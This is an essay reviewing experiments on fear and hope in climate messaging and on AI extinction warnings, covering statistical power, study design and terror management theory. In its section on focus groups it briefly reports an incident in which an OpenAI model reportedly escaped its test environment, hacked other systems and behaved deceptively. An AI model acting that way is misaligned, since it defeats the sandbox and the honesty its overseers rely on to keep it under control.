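Some doubters may reject a dire warning because it conflicts with their belief that the world is fair. Feinberg and Willer (2011) proposed this explanation in *Apocalypse Soon* after two experiments. Many people believe that the world is just, orderly and stable, but a climate catastrophe would harm people who had done nothing to deserve it. Someone who strongly believes in a just world can protect that belief by deciding that the catastrophe isn't real. Feinberg argued in the Association for Psychological Science's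 *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows* that "the scarier the message," the more motivated such people are to deny it.

In one experiment described in Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*, 45 people unscrambled sentences online before answering questions about climate change. Half worked on sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", and the others on sentences saying that it often does not. The task was meant to strengthen or weaken their belief in a just world.

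In the paper's results, dire messages that presented global warming as unsolvable increased scepticism among people with a strong belief in a just world. When the messages offered solutions, scepticism in this group fell. People with a weak belief in a just world did not show this pattern. The result is narrower than the claim in the paper's subtitle, which is that dire messages reduce belief in global warming.

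The evidence is also weak. With 22 or 23 people per group, an experiment can reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.8 or larger, nearly three times the average effect of a fear appeal. In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021), the original researchers called the 2011 studies underpowered and proposed replications with 6,860 people.

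Feinberg and Willer also contributed to *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026). The team ran five replication studies of three highly cited strategies, with 3,216 participants, and found limited evidence that these strategies persuade people. This is a reason to distrust small, famous studies of climate messages in general. The 63-country experiment did not measure belief in a just world, but its dire text did not reduce average belief in climate change. The just-world effect is best treated as an unconfirmed hypothesis.

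### Hopeful messages

A campaigner worried about gloom might switch to a hopeful message. They could say that the problem is already shrinking, describe a good future, or show that people like their audience have won before. Experiments have produced different results for each approach.

News of progress can make people complacent. Global carbon emissions did not grow in 2014, the first such year in four decades. *A cautionary note about messages of hope* (Hornsey and Fielding, 2016) examined whether this news would motivate people. In the main experiment, 431 people read an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral message about progress in cutting emissions. Compared with those who read the pessimistic message, people who read the optimistic one saw climate change as less of a risk, felt less distress and were less motivated to reduce emissions. The good news did not make people feel more able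 to help, although Hornsey and Fielding had considered that it might.

That comparison suggests that reassuring people makes them less motivated if it leads them to think someone else is solving the problem. It does not show that good news motivates people less than no news, because the other message was pessimistic.

Descriptions of a good future have not clearly done better. Troy, Norman and colleagues (2024), in *Can you picture it*, randomly assigned 382 American adults to read one of four blog posts. One described a dark 2040 in which humanity had failed to deal with climate change, and another a bright 2040 in which burning fossil fuels was illegal and farming had been reformed. A third post combined both futures, and a control post was about handwashing. Participants then rated their emotions and how likely they were to take climate action in the next year. On scales from 1 to 7, the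 averages were:

| Post | Fear | Hope | Arguing against the post | Intention to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark future | 3.88 | 2.52 | 3.09 | 4.20 |
| Bright future | 2.07 | 3.99 | 3.57 | 3.78 |
| Both futures | 3.21 | 3.09 | 3.54 | 3.68 |
| Handwashing | 1.63 | 3.55 | 2.86 | 3.65 |

The differences in intention were not statistically significant (p = 0.07). But intention was higher after the dark post than after the handwashing post by a d of about 0.3, the usual size for a fear appeal, and an experiment with about 95 people per group will often fail to detect an effect that small. The study is therefore inconclusive about the dark post. It gives more reason to doubt that combining the two futures brings the benefits of both, since the combined post frightened people without making them more hopeful than the control group.

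The bright post also drew more disagreement than the control post, perhaps because some people found it unrealistic or disliked the policies. The control post was about handwashing, which few people object to, so the comparison is a little unfair.

Troy and colleagues also provide some evidence on collective efficacy, which the large fear-appeal reviews did not test. Before the experiment, they asked participants whether citizens could fight climate change together. The dark post caused more fear in people who thought so than in people who doubted it, and frightened people reported stronger intentions to act. The researchers estimated that fear raised intentions by 0.90 points among people with high collective efficacy and by 0.25 among those with low collective efficacy. They did not randomly assign people to feel afraid, so the link between fear and intention could have another cause. Still,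 how well a frightening message works may depend on whether its audience already believes that citizens can fight climate change together.

Messages about what people can achieve together have better evidence behind them. Goldwert and colleagues tested 17 interventions on 31,324 Americans, and the most consistently effective one stressed both collective efficacy and the emotional rewards of taking part. Its text (described in Goldwert and Vlasceanu's supplementary materials) explained how the Sunrise Movement, a climate activist group, had helped advance national climate policy. Participants watched a video of a climate march, remembered or imagined making a friend through climate action, and read that such action could make them happier.

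This intervention raised public advocacy, such as joining a newsletter or committing to march, by 10 percentage points (d = 0.30). It raised political advocacy, such as signing a petition or writing to a representative, by 6 points (d = 0.16). An intervention that paired threats and injustice with possible solutions did less well. The two interventions differed in much more than tone, so the threat may not explain the gap. In follow-up experiments, efficacy and positive emotion worked better together than either did alone.

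These results complicate the advice to combine a frightening threat with an effective response, because the intervention that worked best hardly needed the threat. Most Americans have heard about the dangers of climate change for years, but a campaigner warning about a less familiar danger may still have to explain it before a story about successful protests makes sense.

### Costly action is harder to change

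After their replications, Voelkel and colleagues tested the ten most-cited climate messaging strategies in an experiment on 13,544 Americans. Six messages changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points and worked about as well for Republicans as for Democrats. None increased donations to environmental causes. In *How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides* (Reinhart and Pobis, 2026), Voelkel compares a short message to a session of physical therapy, which shows what would have to change for a lasting improvement but does not permanently fix the problem.

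According to a summary of the study on Fabio Giglietto's website, a text about the scientific consensus raised belief in climate change by about 3 points, the most of any message, but lowered donations by about 4. A message evidently doesn't have to be dire to improve survey answers while reducing donations.

Goldwert and colleagues had more success with donations. The intervention that most increased real giving described America's national parks as sacred places that pollution was defiling, and asked people how disgusted they felt. It raised donations by 7% of the maximum possible amount. The message was alarming in its own way, so its success is a reason not to treat all negative emotions alike. Voelkel and colleagues also tested a message about purity, which increased concern but not donations. It is unclear why the results differed.

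Some messages also led more people to write to their representatives. In Goldwert and colleagues' control group, 41% wrote a letter, which the researchers delivered. The most effective intervention for this outcome presented climate change as a threat to the American way of life and protecting the environment as patriotic. It raised the odds of writing a letter by 27%, which corresponds to about 47% of people writing one.

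The numbers might be much smaller in a campaign, since these participants had agreed to take a survey and had the letter form in front of them. Information alone may have even less effect. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (2025), another comparison of many strategies, found that telling people the size of their carbon footprint did not change their behaviour.

### Fatalism is a belief, not a feeling

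Climate fatalism is the belief that nothing people do now can make a difference, often expressed as "it is too late". Like despair, it differs from fear and can leave a person quite calm. It also differs from expecting the worst. According to the UCI School of Social Ecology, Billet and colleagues at the University of British Columbia developed a questionnaire about the end of the world. It has separate measures for how near people think the end is and how much personal control they think they have.

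Gloomy beliefs can be associated with more action or less, depending on what people are gloomy about. Undark's *The Upside of Climate Pessimism* (2024) describes a survey that distinguished constructive doubt, such as the belief that "most people are unwilling to take individual action", from fatalistic doubt, such as the belief that humans can't affect the climate "because you can't fight Mother Nature". People with more constructive doubt were more willing to contact officials, sign petitions and support climate policies, while people with more fatalistic doubt were less engaged. Hope was also associated with more engagement when it rested on trust that humanity would rise to the occasion, but with less when it rested on trust that nature would solve the problem.

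These are correlations, so political activity may have shaped the beliefs. The statement about Mother Nature also combines fatalism with doubt that humans cause climate change. Someone who thinks humans caused the problem and have run out of time to fix it might disagree with the statement, so the result may apply more to sceptics than to people who think it is too late.

Estimates of how common fatalism is depend heavily on the question asked. Troy and colleagues cite a 2021 survey by Hickman and colleagues as evidence that many people think humanity is unlikely to overcome climate change. But a person can expect failure without thinking it inevitable. In Troy and colleagues' own sample, the average rating was 5.1 out of 7, well above the midpoint, for whether citizens could tackle climate change together, but only 3.2 for whether the government handles social problems, including climate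 change, in everyone's interest. On average, participants doubted the government more than the possibility of collective action. The sample was small and recruited online, and it could include a fatalistic minority despite the high average, so these figures don't give a national rate.

Researchers don't yet know whether dire messages make people fatalistic. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest fatalism as one possible reason for the fall in tree planting, but they did not ask participants whether they thought it was too late. In Troy and colleagues' experiment, the dark post left people less hopeful than the handwashing post did, yet their intentions to act were no lower. A drop in hope is therefore not enough to show fatalism. To test for it, researchers would have to ask people before and after the message whether they think action can still help, and then see what they do. They would also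 have to repeat the questions over months to learn whether a temporary loss of hope becomes part of lasting climate anxiety.

Until someone does this, a writer can at least avoid stating fatalism as a fact, for example by writing "we are on course to fail" instead of "we have already failed," which leaves no room for a recommended action. Deadlines carry a related risk, because a reader who believes there are five years left to act may conclude in the sixth that it is too late.

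### Matching the message to the response

The table compares the main types of message. "Missing" means that none of these experiments gives a clear answer.

| Response | Dire message | Hopeful message | Threat combined with hope or solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear soon afterwards | Higher (Troy and colleagues) | No reliable change (Troy and colleagues) | Higher (Troy and colleagues) |
| Belief in the problem | No average change (Vlasceanu and colleagues) | Higher among doubters after examples of successful collective action (Vlasceanu and colleagues) | Higher among people with strong just-world beliefs, but unconfirmed (Feinberg and Willer) |
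| Policy support | No average change; lower among doubters (Vlasceanu and colleagues) | Higher after examples of successful collective action, except among sceptics (Vlasceanu and colleagues) | Missing |
| Willingness to share | Up 12.1% (Vlasceanu and colleagues) | Higher, but by less (Vlasceanu and colleagues) | Missing |
| Motivation or intention to act | Higher than after good news (Hornsey and Fielding); inconclusive against a control (Troy and colleagues) | No significant change from a bright future (Troy and colleagues) | No significant change (Troy and colleagues) |
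| Public and political advocacy | Missing | Up 10 and 6 points with collective efficacy (Goldwert and colleagues) | Less effective than efficacy with positive emotion (Goldwert and colleagues) |
| Tree planting | Lower, perhaps because of the time taken (Vlasceanu and colleagues) | No increase (Vlasceanu and colleagues) | Missing |
| Any response a month later | Missing | Missing | Missing |

The last row is empty partly because follow-up is difficult. Goldwert and colleagues contacted their participants again after two weeks, but only a quarter replied, too few to show whether the effects had lasted.

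Campaigners have some reason to make a post alarming if they want it to spread, but they should probably begin with examples of public pressure that worked if they want people to write to a representative. They might try to do both by linking an alarming post to a page about how to help, but these experiments did not test that sequence. The alarming post could also put off unsure readers before they reach the link.

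Expert predictions are a poor substitute for measuring how people respond. In a forecasting study linked to the 63-country experiment, academics predicted the effects on belief and policy support better than the general public did, but neither group could accurately predict the effects on tree planting. A campaign that wants people to write letters should therefore compare its drafts by counting the letters each one prompts, even if it can only afford a small trial.

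## Testing whether extinction warnings raise support for AI regulation

Most experiments on AI extinction warnings measure whether people become more worried about AI, but few report whether they also become more supportive of regulation. The limited evidence suggests that a single article can raise support for a new regulator, at least in the minutes after people read it. It is less clear which tone works best, how long the change lasts, or whether it persists after people read opposing arguments.

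### Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

Critics argue that extinction warnings draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and deepfake pornography. If so, a successful warning could weaken support for rules against those harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American.

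Each participant in the main groups saw five news headlines with their opening lines. One group read about AI catastrophes, another about AI's present harms and a third about its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the quality of the writing would not differ between groups.

The catastrophe headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a scale from 1 to 10, on which the average rose by 0.31 points, about half as much relative to the length of the scale. That rise was not statistically significant after adjusting for the number of tests. The adjustment matters because Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses (published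 them before collecting data). Even if none of the effects were real, about three of 69 tests would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

Concern about present harms did not consistently fall. The best evidence for distraction came from the second experiment, in which people who read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on the 10-point scale (adjusted p = 0.051). In the larger third experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher. All groups thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

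Hoes describes the result cautiously in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The experiments also tested only individuals who had just read headlines. Whether extinction warnings divert research funding or regulators' attention is a separate question, which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats as open.

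Hoes and Gilardi measured whether people supported a petition for responsible AI development and whether they would sign it, and their second experiment added questions about AI governance policies. But the article's main text focuses on distraction and gives no results for these questions. It therefore answers the objection that extinction warnings are a distraction without showing that they raise support for regulation. The data are public, so another researcher could check whether they do.

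### Support for a regulator and support for a pause

An Oxford master's student named Johanna reported policy results from a dissertation experiment conducted before 2025. Johanna randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three explained that future AI systems could cause a catastrophe if bad actors misused them or people lost control of them. The fearful article covered only the risks, the hopeful one stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

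Participants then said whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles raised support significantly above the control group's. Average support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences among the three article groups were not significant.

The fearful article had the largest effect on perceived existential risk, followed by the mixed and then the hopeful one. It cut the share of people who called the risk "extremely low" to a third of the control group's and raised the share who called it "extremely high" from 2% to 9%. It also raised support for a six-month pause on some AI development the most. Both the fearful and the hopeful article slightly increased people's intentions to read more about the risks and to talk about them.

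The fearful article did not produce the most support for a regulator, and Johanna's analysis suggests this was because several influences partly cancelled out. People who felt more fear were more supportive of regulation, which favored the fearful article. But readers found that article less credible, and the hopeful article better convinced them that regulation would work. This fits Bigsby and Albarracín's finding that fear appeals persuade more when they include evidence that the recommended response works.

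The explanation is less certain than the comparison between articles because Johanna could assign which article people read but not what they believed. People who already wanted a regulator may have been more likely to find the article credible and to think regulation would work.

Readers who felt more hopeful supported a pause less. They may have decided that existing safety efforts were going well, much as good news about carbon emissions reduced motivation in Hornsey and Fielding's experiment. Campaigners may therefore need a more frightening article to build support for a pause than for a regulator, though one experiment is limited evidence for this.

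Johanna also urges caution, having tested many outcomes without firm hypotheses and struggled to choose between statistical methods. A reader of the summary pointed out that there was only one article per tone, so something other than tone could explain the differences. For example, the hopeful article might have described regulation better.

### How many people a test needs

With about 300 people in each of Johanna's groups, the lack of a significant difference between the articles says little about whether their tone mattered. Researchers usually want 80% power, which is an 80% chance of getting a statistically significant result if the effect they are looking for is real. For a comparison of two equal groups, the number of people needed per group is

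$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold, and adding 0.84 raises the chance of passing that threshold from 50% to 80%. Because d is squared, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

| True effect (d) | Rough change from 50% support, in points | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.29, the average fear appeal in Tannenbaum and colleagues | 14.5 | 187 |
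| 0.23 | 11.5 | 297 |
| 0.14, their average for the general population | 7 | 801 |
| 0.10 | 5 | 1,570 |
| 0.06, Bigsby and Albarracín's average for environmental messages | 3 | 4,361 |

Groups of 300 can therefore reliably detect only effects of about 0.23 or more. *The As-If Machine* (2026), which tested ways of making distant policy risks feel close, gives the same figure for its planned groups of 300. Groups of that size may be adequate for comparing an article with no article. But the difference in effect between two articles that both warn about AI is probably smaller, and detecting a difference of 0.1 would need 1,570 people per group.

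A significant result from a small experiment can be misleading. Suppose the true difference is 0.1 and a researcher recruits 300 people per group. The experiment would have only about a 23% chance of reaching significance, and would reach it only if the measured difference exceeded 0.16. Any significant result in the right direction would therefore exaggerate the true effect by at least 60%.

Comparisons between subgroups need even more people. To test whether an article works better on Democrats than on Republicans, a researcher has to estimate its effect on each party separately and then compare the two estimates. If the sample is split evenly between the parties, detecting a given difference between these effects takes four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size. Detecting a difference of 0.2 would need about 1,570 people per group.

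### Changes of mind without a comparison group

Other studies surveyed the same people before and after a message but had no control group. The earliest is the Existential Risk Observatory's *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*. The Observatory, an advocacy group, showed 500 American and Dutch people an article or video in December 2022. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised it more than articles.

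The group repeated the exercise in April 2023 with American participants and newer material. In the Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the news*, average concern rose after every item, by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a 0-to-10 scale. The extinction estimate rose most, by 11 points, after a Time article by Eliezer Yudkowsky that called for AI development to be shut down. So even a very alarming message with a drastic demand did not put this audience off on average.

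The share of people who wanted AI companies to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months also rose, from 24% before seeing the material to 39% afterwards, according to the Existential Risk Observatory's *Unveiling the American public opinion on AI moratorium*. Support for a government moratorium, if the companies did not pause quickly, rose from 22% to 35%. With the Fox News material, however, the share wanting companies to pause fell.

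With only 50 people per item, the ranking of the items means little. If half of such a group supports a pause, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points. The Fox News result may also partly reflect who took part. The Observatory recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and a commenter warned that its American users are unusually liberal and educated, with 74% having voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Only 55% to 62% of those who saw the Fox items had some trust in the channel, compared with more than 80% for The Economist, CNBC, CNN and Time.

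A more basic problem is that people's answers change even when nothing has persuaded them. In 2024 the research group AI Impacts asked about 500 people for the probability that advanced AI would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment, showed them one of 11 short arguments and then asked again. According to *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, 20% gave a higher answer, 15% gave a lower one, and the average rose by only about 1.3 points. People changed their answers more often when they used a slider, presumably because it is hard to select the same number twice.

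One of the 11 arguments was a decoy. AI Impacts introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only content was that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People rated it the third most compelling, although it did little to raise their estimates. An audience could therefore tell a campaigner that a message was convincing even if it had no relevant content.

In a pilot study by Noah Wilson, 100 people each read one of four short texts and then said how it had changed their views. About 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic AI risks, and about 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. People who have just read a warning can easily guess which answer the researcher hopes for, and 20 of the 100 were Wilson's friends and family. Wilson also interprets a statistic called Cohen's f as evidence that the texts had a moderate effect on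 concern. In this design, f measures how much the four texts differed in their effects, not how much any of them changed people's minds, and the differences were not significant.

### The Harvard event

Kestin and Soares measured changes more carefully, by asking people at their Harvard event the same questions before and after it. Besides the rise of about six points in the average risk estimate, the share who felt very or completely confident in their estimate rose from 17% to 28%. People who had heard least about the subject moved most:

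| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | -4 |

The pattern is plausible, since newcomers have more to learn from a talk. But Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. Someone who had just heard several surprising arguments might have concluded they had known little, which would put the most persuaded people in the lower familiarity categories. The fall among experts comes from two people.

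About 180 people attended an evening talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 89 of them answered both surveys. Because the audience chose to attend, a randomly chosen group of voters might react quite differently, and some might leave. If people who were unimpressed skipped the second survey, the results would overstate how much the audience's views changed.

Kestin and Soares calculate that their data fit a general upward movement 3,734 times better than equal numbers of upward and downward changes. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the rise, but the study had no control group. Showing that the arguments caused the rise would require comparison with a group that heard a talk on another subject.

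Soares also had a stake in the result, since he was studying the effect of his own talk about his own book. These weaknesses don't show that the figures are wrong, and the two men acknowledge most of them. They also report the fall among experts, even though it doesn't help their case. Still, an independent team should repeat the study before campaigners rely on it.

The study also didn't ask about any specific policy. The closest question was whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and agreement rose from 93% to 96%, leaving little room for a further increase. When estimating the risk, participants had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so a person could put the danger at 90% and still think that a proposed law would make no difference.

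### Using a real incident instead of expert warnings

Americans have heard more about the risk of human extinction from AI since the Existential Risk Observatory's first experiments. When the Observatory asked Americans to list three possible causes of human extinction, 7% mentioned AI in December 2022 and 34% did in 2026, according to its *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. If people new to the idea change their minds most, the articles from 2022 and 2023 might persuade fewer people today. But recent events may have made the same warnings easier to believe.

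Focus groups from the summer of 2026 suggest that events do help. The research firm Engagious played scripts about AI risk to conservative and liberal men and women, who used dials to rate what they heard. In the first round, the script said people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives did not.

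In the second round, Engagious replaced the executives with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped from its isolated test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a sizable persuasive effect and says participants no longer dismissed the future risks as implausible scaremongering.

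The comparison was not randomised. The two rounds took place weeks apart, and Engagious made other changes to the script, such as admitting that the danger sounds like science fiction. People in a focus group can also influence each other. An inexpensive survey experiment could settle the question by giving half the participants the executives' warnings and the other half the incident, with the rest of the script unchanged.

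AI Impacts also found that, of the arguments it tested, the one from expert opinion did worst at raising risk estimates. Participants, whose own estimates had averaged 24%, were told that experts put the chance of extinction at, for example, 5%. A commenter suggested that the expert figure had pulled their estimates down. A campaigner who cites the 5% median from surveys of AI researchers could have the same problem with an audience that is already worried.

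Engagious also found in its first round that people supported all six policies in the script whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. If that holds more widely, extinction warnings may do little to raise support for moderate rules like these. They could still affect support for more drastic policies, such as a pause, or how important people consider the issue. The script began with nearer harms, including those to jobs and children. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach et al., 2025) examines this choice of subject.

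### How to run a sound test

A campaign might draft two messages, one fearful and one hopeful, both asking for a law that would require companies to get government approval before training the most powerful AI systems. It would want to know whether either message raises support for the law, and which raises it more.

The test first needs a control group that does something equally long and tiring, since the length of the exercises probably distorted the tree-planting results in the 63-country climate experiment. *The As-If Machine* provides a good model. Some participants used an AI tool to write a story related to the policy risk, while the control group spent the same time using the tool to write about meeting a celebrity or about sounds turning into colours. A campaign testing articles could give its control group an equally long article about gardening. It could also have another group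 read a decoy argument like the one about music, to measure how much people's support changes merely because a text is presented as a warning.

Each tone then needs several articles. The campaign might write four pairs, matching the two articles in each pair on facts, length and description of the law so that they differ only in tone. If the fearful version raises support more in all four pairs, tone is a reasonable explanation. If it does so in only one, that article probably has some other advantage. Ratings of fear, credibility and whether the law would work would help explain the result, but they should come after the policy questions so that they don't influence those answers.

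The policy questions should state what people would have to give up, because this can change their answers considerably. *The AI Safety Majority*, from the advocacy group AI Policy Institute, found that 57% of voters wanted to ban a local data centre when the alternative was one with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% did when the alternative was one with mandatory safeguards. Someone who tested a message using only the first question could conclude that people support a ban when some of them would prefer safeguards.

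Regulation can slow progress or help foreign competitors. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, a February 2026 survey, asked voters to weigh safety rules against the loss of America's lead, and they favoured the rules. The campaign could ask, "Would you support this law if it delayed useful AI products by two years?" and randomly vary the length of the delay. This would show how long a delay people would accept and whether the warning made them accept a longer one.

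*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a fuller version of this approach, varying several features of a proposed regulation at once, such as whether it favoured safety or innovation. People who considered AI unpredictable preferred safety more strongly. This is a correlation, so researchers still need to test whether a message that makes AI seem less predictable would change people's choices.

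Opponents will reply to a real campaign, so half of each group should also read a counter-message before answering. In AI Impacts' first round, each argument for AI risk came with counterarguments, and of 40 people, 21 lowered their risk estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose slightly overall. The sample was tiny, but a similar reversal could make a draft that works on its own fail once opponents reply. The counter-message should be what opponents would recognise as their best case. Engagious tested a script praising AI's benefits and found that people widely disbelieved its claims about health, food and the economy, but that script may have been weaker than the opposition's best case.

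A message can improve survey answers without leading to more action, as several did in the climate experiments. The campaign should therefore include a real action, such as a petition that it will deliver. The British organisation Social Change Lab included such a petition in a March 2026 trial with 3,467 adults, and over a quarter signed, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*.

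A month later, the campaign should ask everyone the same policy questions again, without showing them the articles again. It should also measure distress before the articles, straight afterwards and at the follow-up, asking about sleep, concentration and how hard people find it to stop thinking about AI. An average could hide a few people who are badly affected, so the campaign should report how many got much worse in each group, including the control group. It should also check whether more people dropped out after reading the frightening articles, because if the most distressed participants skip the second survey, the results will understate the distress.

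*As-If Machine* warned people about serious medical content in both the recruitment notice and the consent form of its first study. A test of extinction warnings should give a similar notice to both the treatment and control groups. The notice may keep anxious people out of the study, and the results would then understate the distress that the same articles could cause among the general public.

Before collecting any data, the campaign should publish its main outcome measure, sample size and planned analysis. Choosing one main outcome, such as support for the law with a two-year delay, avoids the problem Johanna had with too many outcomes. The campaign can still examine everything else if it labels those results exploratory.

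The full design has three groups (fearful, hopeful and control), each split by whether people see the counter-message. Detecting a difference of 0.1 between any two of the six groups requires about 9,420 people. If only half return after a month, the campaign must recruit 18,840 to keep the same power at the follow-up. Wilson paid $125.71 for 80 participants, or about $1.57 each, for a very short survey. At that rate the first round alone would cost nearly $30,000, and a longer survey would cost more.

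A campaign that cannot afford this should make fewer comparisons rather than use smaller groups. It could compare only its preferred draft with the control article and have everyone also read the counter-message, which would take 3,140 people and cost about $4,900 at Wilson's rate. This would show whether the draft is likely to help at all once opponents have replied, but not which tone is better.

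## Choosing between extinction and nearer harms as the subject of a message

A campaigner who fears that AI will end humanity could talk about jobs or children instead and still ask for the same law. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend this in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* because years of extinction warnings have not produced a mass movement. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose president co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thinks people who expect extinction should say so. The two sides disagree about what persuades people and how strong a law has to be to prevent the worst outcome.

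### The case for jobs and children

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans to find out which of 18 messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The messages covered six themes, with three messages on each. Those about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did well. Weapons of mass destruction scored modestly, inequality and mental health scored lower, and existential risk scored lowest.

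Existential risk ranked last or second-last of the six themes in most groups and fourth among people aged 18 to 24, although the abstract calls it the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". The messages about weapons appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, so some audiences may prefer messages that describe a catastrophe as a security threat.

With three messages per theme, one poor message can noticeably lower a theme's average score. "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore" did so poorly that removing it would raise the mental health average to about zero. The extinction theme might also have ranked differently with three other messages.

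Trippenbach and colleagues also found that few people searched Google for "AI extinction", even around the 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press reported the suicide of a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. This suggests that a story about one child can interest people in regulation, though Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that search data are volatile and a poor guide to lasting support.

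Participants in their focus groups cared a great deal about employment but rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics. Many thought it was up to them to retrain. Messages about jobs, the highest-scoring theme, may therefore lead people to sign up for a course rather than call a legislator.

### What a ranking of messages can show

The survey used maximum difference scaling. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and the respondent picked the most and the least compelling. Each person answered 15 questions, and each message appeared about 3,500 times on average. Because respondents have to choose between messages, they can't rate all of them highly.

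Suppose 100 people see the same four messages once. A message's score is the number of people who picked it as most compelling minus the number who picked it as least compelling. The last two columns show how many people in two imaginary towns would call their representative after reading each message, if 5% would call without reading anything.

| Message | Most compelling | Least compelling | Score | Would call, town A | Would call, town B |
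|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 45 | 10 | +35 | 20% | 5% |
| Children | 30 | 15 | +15 | 17% | 4% |
| Weapons | 15 | 25 | -10 | 14% | 3% |
| Extinction | 10 | 50 | -40 | 11% | 2% |

In town A, the extinction message more than doubles the number of calls. In town B, none of the messages helps, and the extinction message cuts the number of calls by more than half. Both towns could still have the same scores, so a campaigner could not tell them apart from the scores alone.

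Every question produces one "most" and one "least", so the scores always add up to zero and some message must have a negative score even if all of them work. A message's score also depends on which others it is compared with, so the same extinction message might come first against three dull ones about software standards.

People may also pick the message they already agree with. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 and found that job loss was the most common fear about AI in every state, held by 64% overall. A message about jobs can seem compelling because it repeats what most readers already think, and it may then change fewer minds than an extinction message that seems less compelling. AI Impacts' decoy argument about music showed that ratings of how compelling an argument is can mean little.

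The survey gives good evidence that Americans in October 2025 preferred its messages about jobs and children to its messages about extinction. This is useful for choosing a headline but doesn't show that the headline would lead to action, because the survey didn't record whether people signed petitions or made calls. Campaigners can easily read too much into the ranking. For example, *Messages, frames and messengers*, a proposal for a new AI communications body, describes the messages about jobs and children as the ones that "mobilised best".

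### Do people avoid messages about death?

Trippenbach and colleagues explain the low score for extinction partly with terror management theory. According to this theory, awareness of death makes people anxious, and they protect themselves by clinging to their self-esteem and their culture's values. The researchers infer that a slogan like "everyone dies" will attract attention and then make most people dismiss it.

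A central finding behind the theory has not held up well. In a 1994 experiment by Greenberg and colleagues, people who had been thinking about their own death defended their worldview more strongly. Klein, Cook and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Many Labs 4*, with 2,220 participants at 21 labs. They did not reproduce the finding, either with procedures developed with the original authors' help or with procedures that other researchers designed alone. According to the Center for Open Science, the project compared the two to test whether a lack of expertise explained failed replications.

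The average effect was 0.07, with a confidence interval from -0.03 to 0.17. With an effect that small, someone reminded of death would defend their worldview more strongly than someone in the control group about 52% of the time. In a 2010 meta-analysis of the earlier literature, Burke and colleagues found an average effect of 0.82, which corresponds to 72%.

Analysts can get different answers from the same data depending on which labs and participants they include. In *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* (2020), Haaf, Hoogeveen and colleagues tried many such combinations, and most gave evidence against the mortality salience effect, according to Bayesian Spectacles' *Preprint*. Another team found no effect on patriotism among 101 Norwegians or 784 Americans (*Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures*).

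One part of the theory has held up in replication. Rife and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, found in 22 labs with 3,447 people that reminders of death bring death-related thoughts to mind, especially if researchers measure them immediately. An extinction warning probably does the same, but the claim that people then become defensive has weaker support.

Even a successful replication would have been indirect evidence, because the classic experiments measured how people defend their country or culture, not whether they reject the message that reminded them of death. The fear-appeal research is more relevant, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found that mentioning death made no reliable difference to persuasion.

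The ranking also fits terror management theory poorly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about extinction, even though those weapons could kill the respondent too. Some people surely avoid extinction warnings, since strong fear appeals increase avoidance on average, but the theory is a poor reason to expect that most will.

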